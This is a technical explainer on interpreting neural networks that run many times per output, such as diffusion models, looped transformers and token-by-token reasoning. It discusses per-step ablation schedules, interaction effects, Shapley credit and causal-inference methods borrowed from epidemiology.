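# Interpreting models whose computation unfolds over many iterative steps

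## How one network comes to run many times

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They try to identify which parts of the network contributed to an answer and what each part did. Much of this work assumes that the network runs once to produce an answer, with each layer transforming the output of the one before it. Many widely used models instead run the same network many times. An image generator applies its network to a noisy picture dozens of times. A language model that reasons in writing runs once for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so a long solution can take thousands of runs.

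An explanation of such a model has to specify which run of the network it concerns, and a few terms make that easier. A *step* is one application of the repeated network. The *carried state* is everything that one step passes to the next. The *unrolled graph* shows the whole computation, with a separate copy of the network for every step. A *firing* is one use of a component at one step, which is a single node in that graph. The components are mostly parts of transformers. In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions (words or image patches), and feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Both add their output to the *residual stream*, a running vector at each position. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that a network computes.

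### Four families and their update rules

An image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes more and more random noise into a clean image $x_0$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise in the mixture $x_t$. Generation runs in the opposite direction, from pure noise $x_T$ to a finished picture. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a systematic review of 81 studies, give the usual update as

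$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t\eta$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal that remains after one noising step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of those shares up to $t$, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. Because $t$ counts down, high values of $t$ come early in the run.

Only the noisy image carries over from one step to the next, so what an attention head computes at one step can affect the next only by changing that image. In Stable Diffusion and related models, the image is a compressed encoding that a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. At every step, the network also receives the fixed text prompt and the current noise level $t$ from outside the loop.

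Many recent models use a simpler recipe called rectified flow, which *Focusing on What Matters* (2026) states compactly. The noisy image $x_t = t x_1 + (1-t)x_0$ is a linear mixture of noise $x_1$ and data $x_0$, and the network estimates the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$. A step of size $dt$ moves the image to $x_t - v\,dt$. Subtracting $t v$ instead gives the network's current estimate of the finished image, so an observer can watch that estimate develop long before the run ends.

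Lakhani and colleagues say a run takes tens to many hundreds of steps, but developers have since reduced that number considerably. *Phased DMD* (2025) describes a video model that needs four. The network can also run more than once per step. Under classifier-free guidance, a common way to make the output match the prompt more closely, each step runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty one, then extrapolates from the difference between the two results.

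Text diffusion applies the same idea to language. In the plain version that *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers, one network takes all the tokens of a draft and returns a new version of all of them, $k$ times over. DiffusionGemma, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, carries more than the draft. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, set out its loop in full. A *canvas* $o$ of $C$ tokens starts out random. At step $t$ the network turns the previous canvas, together with a matrix $S$ of extra vectors, into logits, which are scores for every word of the vocabulary at every position:

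$$\ell^t = f_\theta(o^{t-1}, S^{t-1}), \qquad S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t/\tau_t)\,W_E$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the temperature $\tau_t$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the run, which sharpens the probabilities. To make the new canvas, a sampler draws a candidate token at each position, keeps it where the network's uncertainty is low, and replaces it with noise where the uncertainty is high. The matrix $S^t$, which Engels and colleagues call self-conditioning, preserves part of the information that sampling discards. $W_E$ holds one embedding vector for each word, so if "cat" and "dog" each have probability one half at a position, the canvas gets at most one of them, while $S^t$ gets the midpoint of their vectors. Any token can change at any step, and later words can influence earlier ones. Runs take at most 48 steps and usually 12 to 16, since sampling stops once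 the predictions have settled. For longer outputs, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

In a looped transformer the repetition happens inside the network, before any output appears. The model runs one block of layers several times with the same weights, and each run is a *pass*. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey from November 2026, write the basic form as

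$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{r+1} = F_\theta(h_r), \qquad \hat y = G(h_R)$$

where $P$ prepares the input, $F$ is the repeated block and $G$ reads off the prediction after $R$ passes. The carried state is a hidden vector for each token, and nothing in the loop turns it into words or pixels. Most actual designs are less bare than this, and a fuller rule in the same survey covers them:

$$h_{r+1} = F_{\theta,\phi_r}(h_r;\, c,\, s_r)$$

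The same encoded input $c$ enters at every pass, $s_r$ is a signal that depends on the pass, and $\phi_r$ is a small set of weights used only in that pass. Weight sharing is called *strict* if the design has no $\phi_r$ and *relaxed* if it does. The designs that Le and colleagues catalogue differ mainly in which of these terms they use.

| Architecture | What repeats | What varies or re-enters besides the state |
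|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | One layer | An encoding of the pass number |
| Huginn | A core of four layers | The encoded input re-enters unchanged; the first state is random |
| Relaxed Recursive Transformer | A block of several layers | Small corrections to the weights, separate for each pass |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | A block that updates selected tokens | A router for each pass, and so the set of tokens |
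| HRM-Text | Two coupled modules | Several updates of the lower module for each one of the upper |

Some models also vary the number of passes. Ouro learns a probability of exiting after each pass, and Huginn was trained with randomly drawn numbers of passes. Older recurrent networks use nearly the same rule, $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$, except that they can receive a new observation $x_t$ at each step.

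Written reasoning needs no special architecture at all. An ordinary language model assigns probabilities to the next token given the prompt $x$ and the text so far. The surrounding program draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again:

$$y_{n+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

The text is passed from step to step. Implementations also store activations from earlier positions, but these can be recomputed from the text and the weights, so storing them only saves time. Sampling matters more than this storage. *Thought Branches* (2025) contrasts the deterministic path through a single forward pass with a reasoning model's sampling from a distribution of possible trajectories, which makes any one transcript a single sample from that distribution. Researchers can also choose the size of a step. The model generates one token at a time, but *Thought Anchors* (2025) treats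 whole sentences as the natural parts of a chain of reasoning.

The borders between the families are not sharp. Some experimental models feed back a continuous vector instead of a written token. Le and colleagues do not count that as looping, because it adds positions to the sequence without repeating layers over an existing one. Other models combine two loops. *DyLoMo-DiT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced an image diffusion model with a looped middle. Its recommended schedule makes three passes through the shared layers per denoising step in the low-noise half of the run and one per step in the high-noise half, for a total of 500 passes over 250 steps. Identifying a firing in this model therefore requires both the denoising step and the pass.

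### Shared weights and shared function

A component's contribution can change from one pass to the next even though its weights are fixed. Consider a loop whose state is one number, with the rule $h_{r+1} = h_r + \max(0, 3 - h_r)$ and a start at $h_0 = 1$. Its single unit adds 2 on the first pass, which brings the state to 3, and adds nothing on any later pass. Its average contribution over four passes is 0.5, an amount it doesn't add on any individual pass.

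Real networks differ from this toy example in two ways that widen the gap. First, most diffusion models, and some looped ones, also receive a step signal, which can directly switch parts of the network on or off. Second, even two firings with identical outputs can have different effects, because different amounts of computation follow them. In a basic loop, a small change $\delta$ in $h_r$ alters the final state by roughly $J_{R-1}\cdots J_{r+1}J_r\,\delta$, where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $h_k$. The matrices differ because the states differ, and a later change passes through fewer of them.

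How much the function of shared weights changes from one pass to another has to be measured. DyLoMo-DiT's routing gives a partial measure because it shows which of those weights each pass uses. The model's feed-forward blocks consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to six out of sixteen experts in each of four groups. Li and colleagues found that little changes between two passes at the same noise level. On the second pass, a token returns to 4.61 of its six experts on average, compared with 2.25 under random choice, and the two passes write similar updates to the residual stream (cosine similarity 0.68 for attention and 0.62 for the feed-forward blocks).

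Across noise levels, by contrast, expert use is nearly constant over long stretches of the run and then changes in every layer at once between $t=560$ and $t=550$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of expert use at these two levels is 0.287, out of a maximum of 0.69, compared with at most 0.0005 between other neighbouring levels on the same grid. 47% of the experts get more than four fifths of their use on one side of this change. Nobody designed the split, and the router has no direct access to the noise level. A version without the loop also switches. Li and colleagues traced a likely cause to the learned encoding of the noise level, which jumps at the same point as the routing.

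So within a single model, one set of weights does nearly the same thing on successive passes and clearly different things at different noise levels. Routing is only partial evidence of this, because it shows which weights were used but not what they contributed to the image. It is still enough to show that we can't determine from the architecture alone whether the passes do the same thing.

Some developers decided against using the same weights at every step. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) found that their denoiser relied on the prompt early in the run and made little use of it late, and they split one pretrained network into specialists for different noise levels. According to *FaceCam* (2026), the video model Wan2.2 also selects its denoiser by noise level. In models like these, "layer 12, head 3" can refer to different weights at early and late steps. In that case, comparing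 the head across steps is more like comparing two models.

### Tools made for a single pass

Some standard interpretability methods read activations, and the rest estimate or test the effects of activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of these methods for language models.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is true, from an activation. A probe's success shows that the information can be decoded from the activation, but not that the network uses it. The *logit lens*, which needs no training, applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state and lists the words that score highest. This works to the extent that intermediate states use the same coordinates as final ones, which is sometimes a poor assumption. A *readout* is any method that, like these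 two, translates an internal state into something legible.

*Sparse autoencoders* address a different difficulty. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as a long list of coefficients $a$, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = aW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

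Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number or size of the active coefficients. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is a *feature*, a direction in activation space that often corresponds to something a person can name. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as wide as the original activation, and the reconstruction is never perfect.

An *attribution score* estimates how much a component contributed to an output $F$. The simplest version multiplies the component's activation by the gradient of $F$ with respect to it, which approximates how much $F$ would fall if the component were removed. This approximation is local and can be very inaccurate where the network is strongly non-linear. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline value to the actual one, and the resulting scores sum exactly to the difference in $F$ between the baseline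 and actual values.

*Ablation* removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures the change. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one from another run. In a well-known experiment that Zhang and colleagues recount, researchers blurred the words "Space Needle" in a prompt until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored clean activations one at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. *Steering* pushes an activation along a chosen direction to give the output some property; *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for chaining such methods together, includes it alongside patching and the logit lens. These interventions give the strongest causal evidence but take the most computation, since each test needs its own run. A network with 500 heads has 500 candidates for ablation in one forward pass, and 25,000 if it runs for 50 steps and each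 head is tested separately at each step.

Most of these tools were developed for single forward passes, as *Thought Anchors* observes of the field in general. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to written reasoning, and the first limitation it lists is that its framework works on static snapshots and could not follow causes through the reasoning process. Diffusion models have always run in repeated steps, but even there only a minority of studies focus on the repetition. Of the 81 studies in the review by Lakhani and colleagues, 43% analyse latent spaces, which mostly means looking for meaningful directions in the noisy images or in the network's activations. Another 20% trace outputs back to training data, and fewer than one in five focus mainly on the denoising process itself. The review's search ended in March 2025, and the balance may have shifted since.

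### When does a "cat" feature matter?

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for "cat" in an image model. Strengthening that feature in one corner early in the run, when the layout is still open, may put the cat there. The same edit may do almost nothing near the end, when the cat's position is settled and only its fur remains to be finished. Whether the feature matters for the picture would then depend on the step, and an average over the steps would hide that difference.

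This case is hypothetical, but *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) reports the same pattern for this kind of edit on Stable Diffusion. The edits used features for bees, books and dogs, and could move the objects early in the run but not from the middle onwards. This order also has a plausible physical basis. *FeRA* (2025) measured a steady shift during denoising from low spatial frequencies, which carry broad shapes, to high ones, which carry fine detail.

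Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of three points in the run, so a feature from the first step has no automatic counterpart at the last. To edit style, they matched features by comparing the words attached to each one. Training one autoencoder on all steps avoids the matching but requires assuming that a direction keeps its meaning from the first step to the last. With either method, the claim that the "cat" feature stops mattering holds only if it is still the same feature.

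## Intervening at one step, at some steps or at all of them

Researchers often study what an attention head does by ablating it and recording how the output changes. If the model uses the same head fifty times per run, they must also choose the steps at which to ablate it. They could ablate it only at step 3, during the first ten steps or at every step, and the effects can differ in size and even in sign.

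### Schedules

In the unrolled graph of a run with $T$ steps, a head has $T$ firings, and researchers can ablate any combination of them. Let $h_t$ be the carried state after step $t$, counted in the order of the run, and let $A(h_{t-1})$ be what the head computes from the state it receives. A switch $s_t$ is 1 when the firing stays on and 0 when the researcher ablates it:

$$h_t = F\big(h_{t-1},\; s_t\,A(h_{t-1})\big), \qquad y = G(h_T)$$

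Here $F$ is the rest of the network and $G$ computes the outcome. A list of switches $s = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$ is a *schedule*, and $Y(s)$ is the outcome under it. Each switch has two positions, so there are $2^T$ schedules: 16 for four steps and about $10^{15}$ for fifty. "The effect of this head" could mean the difference in outcome between the intact run and a run under any other schedule.

Researchers mostly use schedules that turn off one unbroken stretch of steps, from $u$ to $v$:

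$$\Delta_{[u,v]} = Y(s) - Y(1,\dots,1), \qquad s_t = 0 \text{ for } u \le t \le v, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

A single-step intervention is $\Delta_{[t,t]}$, and a sustained one is $\Delta_{[1,T]}$, or $\Delta_{[u,T]}$ if it starts at step $u$. An intervention that covers several steps but ends before step $T$ is windowed. Deleting the head's weights is always a sustained intervention, since the head uses them every time it fires.

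*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ranks and ablates "head applications" in looped models, so the same head can be off on one pass and on for the next. The fraction ablated, between 1% and 20%, is a fraction of head applications rather than of parameters. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) points out that researchers have to track every head at every pass if a model's heads change roles between passes, but can otherwise reuse the labels they have for heads in ordinary transformers.

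*Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) tests both sustained and windowed ablation on a failure of image diffusion models in which one concept in the prompt crowds out another. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, ablating one, two or three heads throughout the run rarely cured the failure, and ablating them only from timestep 50 to 40, the start of the run, gave similar results. The paper concludes that many heads contribute to the failure together. The similar results also fit its finding that the underlying imbalance in attention arises within the first few steps, but showing directly that the later ablations don't matter would require a test that ablates heads only at late steps.

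### Direct and total effects

After a single-step ablation the model runs on, and later steps respond to the altered state. To separate the immediate consequence from these responses, write each step as a change to the carried state, $h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t$. Suppose that ablation at step $t$ turns $u_t$ into $u_t'$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = \Delta_{[t,t]}, \qquad \text{direct effect} = G\big(h_T + u_t' - u_t\big) - G(h_T)$$

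The researcher measures the direct effect by holding every later change $u_{t+1}, \dots, u_T$ at its value from the intact run, and the total effect by letting the later steps recompute their changes. In written reasoning, where each step appends text, a sentence's direct effect is how the answer changes when the researcher alters that sentence and keeps all the later ones word for word. To measure the total effect, the researcher has the model write everything after the altered sentence again. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) draws a similar distinction for components within one pass, between letting a downstream component recompute and clamping it.

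The one-number loop from the previous section, $h_{r+1} = h_r + \max(0, 3 - h_r)$ with $h_0 = 1$, shows how much the two can differ. In the intact run, its unit adds 2 on the first pass and nothing afterwards. If a researcher ablates the first firing, the state stays at 1 and the unit adds 2 on the second pass instead. The total effect on the final state is 0, and the direct effect is −2. Sustained ablation also gives −2, because the unit is ablated on every pass. A null result from a single-step ablation may therefore only mean that the same component made its contribution one step later.

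### Four small models

Schedules can also disagree for reasons other than responses of this kind. In each of the following models, a component outputs $a_t = 1$ at every step regardless of what happens elsewhere, and ablation sets that output to 0.

| Outcome | Change from each single-step ablation | Change with every firing off |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: $y = \max(a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4)$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
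| Opposition: $y = 3a_1 - 3a_2$ | −3, +3 | 0 |
| Fading carry-over: $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + a_t$, $h_0 = 0$, $y = h_4$ | −0.125, −0.25, −0.5, −1 | −1.875 |
| Early commitment: $y = a_1$ in a run of 50 steps | −1, then 0 forty-nine times | −1 |

When a component fires redundantly across steps, any one firing is enough to produce the outcome. Someone who disables it at one step at a time will see no effect, and might wrongly prune it.

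Under opposition, sustained ablation shows no effect because the component raises the outcome by 3 at one step and lowers it by 3 at the next, and these effects cancel. Averaging the single-step effects also gives 0, which makes a highly active component look idle. Averaging their absolute sizes gives 3 but loses their direction.

Fading carry-over has the same form as the equation that *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses for treatments whose effect persists into later periods. Each step halves what it receives from the previous one, so a contribution at step 1 shrinks to $0.5^3 = 0.125$ of its original size by step 4. The single-step effects add up exactly to the joint effect because the system is linear, but they differ eightfold for firings with identical outputs, solely because of when those firings occur in the run.

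In the last model, the average effect per step is $1/50 = 0.02$, but no step has an effect of that size. The first step has an effect of size 1 and the others have none. Adding idle steps to the run would also lower the average without changing anything about the first firing.

### Interactions between firings

Additivity fails in the redundancy model, and the size of the failure has a name. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of patching a set $C$ of components together is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more:

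$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{i \in C} \big[Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{i\})\big] + \sum_{R \subseteq C,\; |R| \ge 2} I(R)$$

Here $Y(C)$ is the outcome when the researcher patches everything in $C$. The theorem concerns components of a single forward pass, but it is an identity about sets of nodes, so it also holds for firings in an unrolled graph. In the redundancy model, the interaction is 0 for every pair and every triple of firings and 1 for all four, so even a researcher who tested every pair of steps would miss the effect.

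Large interactions occur in trained networks. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studies an image classifier that mixes attention blocks with Mamba blocks, a recurrent alternative to attention. Removing all blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the reductions from removing each block alone. These are different blocks in one pass, but they show the pattern of the redundancy model on a large scale.

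Interactions between components can also reverse the sign of an ablation's effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names, for which an earlier study had identified a circuit of 26 heads. Ablating all the other heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.44 logits when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. An effect measured against the intact run therefore need not predict the effect when other components are switched off.

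Kadu and colleagues count how much one-at-a-time patching can miss in an idealised case. They assume that the outcome is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the outputs of $k$ sites, and that each site influences the next linearly. There are $\binom{k+3}{3}$ independent polynomials of this kind, and patching the sites singly constrains $1 + 3k$ of them. This leaves 3 out of 10 undetermined with two sites (30.0%) and 40 out of 56 with five (71.4%). Applying the same formula to fifty firings gives 99.4%. These are shares of the possible interactions, and a trained network may have few of them.

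So it makes sense to test particular interactions directly, which takes four runs. Let $a$ and $b$ be the ordinary outputs of an early and a late firing, and $a'$ and $b'$ their replacements. Then

$$\big[Y(a', b') - Y(a', b)\big] - \big[Y(a, b') - Y(a, b)\big]$$

is the amount by which the effect of the late firing changes once the early one has changed. Researchers have to hold the late firing at the chosen value in each run and not let it recompute. Kadu and colleagues applied this test to two connected heads in GPT-2 small, and the downstream head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. For that pair, then, the single-head measurement carried over well. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

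### Dividing the credit

If single effects don't add up to the joint effect, one can still demand a set of shares that does. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, switches the firings on in every possible order and gives each one its average marginal contribution. With $v(S)$ for the outcome when only the firings in $S$ are on, the share of firing $t$ is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,T\} \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big]$$

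In the redundancy model, whichever firing comes first in an order gets the full credit of 1. Each firing comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/4. This agrees with *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), which derives for Taylor expansions that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among its members. The other three models contain no interactions, and their shares match the single-step effects with the sign reversed.

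*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values inside a transformer to divide an attention head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. The calculation needs only eight combinations of these three inputs. An exact calculation for fifty firings would need all $2^{50}$ schedules, so in practice researchers would have to estimate the values by sampling orderings of the firings.

The shares are also easy to misread as the effect of ablating a firing. In the redundancy model, a firing has a share of 1/4, but ablating it changes nothing. And most of the schedules in the average switch the component on and off erratically, which no natural run would do.

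### Treatments repeated over time

Epidemiologists worked on a closely related problem decades ago. *gfoRmula* (Lin, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of HIV patients whose doctors repeatedly decide whether to start antiretroviral drugs. The count of CD4 immune cells at a visit influences the doctor's decision and also predicts survival, so an analysis that ignores the count mixes the effect of illness into its estimate of the drug's effect. But earlier treatment also raises the count, so an ordinary regression that holds it constant removes part of the drug's effect.

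The theory starts by defining what the treatment is. A *regime* is a rule that fixes the treatment at every time point. It is static if the rule ignores the patient's condition and dynamic if it responds to it, for example by starting the drug once the count falls below a threshold. A regime may also assign treatment at random. Robins's *g-formula* of 1986 then gives the average outcome if everybody had followed a regime. Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models*, write it for a fixed sequence $\bar a_T = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ in a form equivalent to

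$$\mathbb{E}\{Y(\bar a_T)\} = \int \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \bar x_T, \bar a_T\big] \prod_{t=1}^{T} p\big(x_t \mid \bar x_{t-1}, \bar a_{t-1}\big)\, d\bar x_T$$

where $x_t$ is the patient's condition at time $t$ and a bar denotes the history up to that time. In words, let the condition evolve as it does in patients with the same history, impose the chosen treatment at every step, and average the outcomes. Frauen, Hatt and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects from Patient Trajectories*, compute the same quantity backwards, as a nest of averages that begins with the last time point.

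Since there are as many static regimes as schedules, statisticians usually add a simplifying assumption. A *marginal structural model* describes the average outcome as a simple function of the treatment sequence. Bonvini and colleagues give as a common example

$$\mathbb{E}\{Y(\bar a_T)\} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t$$

under which only the number of treatments matters and their timing doesn't. This is also what a researcher implicitly assumes when reporting one average effect per step. The four small models show the cost. A least-squares fit of this form to all schedules gives $\beta_1 = 0$ for opposition, although half of the schedules shift the outcome by 3. For early commitment it gives the misleading 0.02 again. In the redundancy model timing really is irrelevant, but the outcome isn't linear in the count, and the fit predicts a difference of 0.5 between all firings on and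 all off when the true difference is 1.

A more flexible alternative keeps a separate effect for each time point. *DeepBlip* (Ma, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2025) uses *structural nested mean models*, which break the joint effect into "blips". A blip is the effect of one more treatment after a given history, with a fixed reference policy in force from then on. If the reference policy in the redundancy model is "off", the first firing has a blip of 1 and the other three have blips of 0. Single-step ablation gave 0 to every firing, and the Shapley value gave 1/4 to each. All three results are correct, but the methods measure different quantities.

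Much of this vocabulary applies to networks. A schedule of ablations is a static regime, while the rule "ablate the head whenever it attends to the subject of the sentence" is a dynamic one. Lin and colleagues also describe interventions that depend on the *natural value of treatment*, the value that would have occurred if the intervention had stopped just before that point. Halving a head's output at every step is one example, because the amount removed depends on what the head would have produced, which earlier halvings have already changed. A firing affects later firings through the carried state, just as treatment affects later treatment through the patient's condition.

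In *Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders*, Díaz, Williams and Rudolph (2022) define the direct effect of a treatment sequence as the part that bypasses an intermediate variable at every time point. They draw the intermediate variable at random from its distribution under another regime, because nobody can observe one patient under two regimes at once. Researchers can, however, run the same network under both regimes, record the activations in the first run and insert them into the second.

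Confounding, the main obstacle in medicine, is mostly absent when researchers intervene on a network. The researcher decides at which steps to intervene, so the state can influence that choice only if the regime provides for it. Researchers also don't need to estimate how the state evolves, because the model computes it. Running the model under a schedule (many times, if it samples) evaluates the g-formula directly. Confounding is a problem only when researchers observe without intervening. For example, if a head is more active in runs that end with a correct answer, an easy prompt may have caused both the activity and the correct answer.

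Published applications to AI concern the text that enters and leaves a model. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) applies the idea of regimes to AI-mediated conversations, and *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) treats successive segments of text as repeated treatments. *DeepBlip* and Frauen and colleagues use neural networks to estimate effects on patients. For firings inside a network, the theory so far supplies good definitions by analogy but is not an established method.

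### Keeping paired runs comparable

Most iterated models draw random numbers, such as the starting noise of a diffusion model or the sampled tokens of a language model. If the intact run and the ablated run use different draws, chance contributes to the difference between them. The variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y' - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(Y') + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y', Y)$$

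so sharing the draws helps to the extent that it makes the two outcomes rise and fall together. A common seed at the start doesn't guarantee this. An ablation can change how many numbers the program consumes, for instance when the model stops sampling as soon as its predictions settle, and from then on the two runs receive different draws. Tying each draw to its step and position avoids the problem. Even then the result holds for one seed, and an average effect requires many seeds. A run in which the intervention code is active but changes nothing is a useful check. When Kousar and Zia did this, all predictions stayed identical.

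Comparisons between steps need another control, because steps can differ in how fragile they are. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average, then applied a perturbation of exactly the same size but with its channels shuffled, so that it no longer matched anything the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled versions reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with a pooled difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, removing the real content reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version did. Similarly, a peak at step 5 in an ablation study could mean that step 5 is sensitive to any disturbance, rather than that its content is important. Applying a size-matched perturbation at every step would distinguish the two explanations.

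Running many interventions also makes many of them look effective by chance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends using matched controls on data not used to select the heads, choosing a continuous measure that hasn't hit its floor or ceiling, and verifying exactly where the ablation acts. On its copying task, a common but faulty way of zeroing heads gave scores almost uncorrelated with those from a corrected version ($r = 0.057$), and the five most important heads under each method did not overlap.

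### States the model never reaches

Epidemiologists require *positivity*, meaning that every treatment in the regime must have some chance of occurring among patients with the relevant history. Any schedule of interventions can be run on a network, but a related problem remains, because ablating a firing gives the next step a state that may never have occurred in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs and influence behaviour only under an intervention. An edit can then produce the expected output by a route that the model never normally uses.

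Sustained edits make this worse. Suppose that each edit displaces the state by 1 and each step multiplies the existing displacement by $c$. With $c = 0.5$, the displacement levels off near 2. After 50 steps, it reaches 50 with $c = 1$ and exceeds 1,100 with $c = 1.1$. Whether a sustained edit keeps the state within its normal range thus depends on whether the loop shrinks disturbances. If the loop shrinks them strongly, however, later steps can undo a single edit. Mean ablation should replace a component's output with its average at the step being edited, because an average over all steps may not resemble the output at any of them.

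A partial check is to compare edited states with natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and added noise in the language model Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Stronger evidence came from edits at a neighbouring control position, which displaced the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. In an iterated model, the comparison has to use natural states from the same step, and researchers should repeat it at later steps, where displacements may have grown. Distance alone can't show whether an intervention is valid. As *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, displacement can be harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and in a real network there is no ground truth about which interventions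 succeed for the right reason.

### Sufficient firings and necessary firings

Patching and ablation can also disagree when both stay within the normal range. Patching an activation from a donor run into a receiving run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to produce the donor's outcome. Ablation tests whether the component is *necessary* for the outcome the run already has. In the redundancy model, turning on one firing in a run where all firings are off restores the whole outcome, yet no single firing is necessary in the intact run.

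Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves how far the two tests can come apart. In this model, several components each add a term to a score, and the sign of the score is the decision. Component $i$ contributes $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$. For a donor $x_A$ and a receiver $x_B$,

$$\text{patching changes the score by } \beta_i\big[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big], \qquad \text{ablation changes it by } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

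Patching measures how a component's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures its contribution on one of them, and the size of one effect does not limit the size of the other. Khemais gives an example with two or more components. The receiver's score is −1, and each component contributes −0.5 on the receiver and +1 on the donor. Patching any one component adds 1.5 to the score and flips the decision. Ablating any one adds 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the decision unchanged.

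Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Restoring one head in an otherwise corrupted run raised the preference for the correct name by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting the same head in an otherwise clean run lowered the preference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth among the 144 heads.

The terms in Khemais's model could stand for firings of one head at different steps. Patching would then make every step look decisive, while ablation would make none look decisive. The correspondence is only approximate. The proof assumes that removing one term leaves the others unchanged, but later firings in a loop read a state that earlier ones helped to make. In Khemais's tests on small transformers, the additive model predicted the effects of ablations less accurately when the components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 configurations).

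Khemais also proves that, for a single component in a single pass, editing its weights has exactly the same effect as making the equivalent change to its activation. The proof relies on the component's input being computed before its weights are used. In a loop, the edited weights help to produce the component's input on the next pass, so a weight edit matches an activation edit only if the researcher repeats the activation edit at every pass. A single-step patch and a weight ablation therefore differ in which steps they change as well as in what they test.

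## Adding up attribution scores over steps

Attribution scores take less compute than interventions, because a single backward pass through the unrolled graph can give a score for every step. Researchers can keep these values separate, as a *step-resolved score*, or reduce them to one number. The table shows four invented components, each with scores at four steps.

| Scores at steps 1 to 4 | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Mean | Largest absolute value |
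|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 6, −6, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The signed sum gives the net contribution over the whole run. It makes sense only if the scores are parts of one quantity, as monthly gains and losses are parts of a year's profit. The first three components have the same signed sum, and the last has a signed sum of 0 because its effects cancel, as in the opposition model of the previous section.

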